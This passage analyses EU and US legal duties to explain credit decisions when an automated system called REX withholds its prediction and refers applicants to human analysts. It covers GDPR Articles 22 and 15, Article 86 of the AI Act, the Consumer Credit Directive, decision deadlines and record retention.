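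In the EU, an applicant deferred to an analyst because the automated explanation was too poor could have a weaker right to an explanation than one whose explanation passed. If the analyst really makes the decision, it is no longer based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and the bank can argue that Article 15(1)(h) doesn't either. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions based on the system's output, which REX has withheld. The Consumer Credit Directive is the applicant's best remaining basis for requesting an explanation, but the bank might reply that automated processing played no significant part in its assessment. The bank can prevent this disadvantage by requiring analysts to write down their reasons and sending them to every deferred applicant.

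Deferral does not extend the time limits. In the US, the 30 days normally start when the bank has a complete application, so a five-week queue would put the bank in breach however good the analysts' reasons were. Lenders must also keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. Whether a withheld prediction counts as such information is arguable. It is safer to keep the prediction with its explanation, since a regulator investigating the weekday would ask for both.
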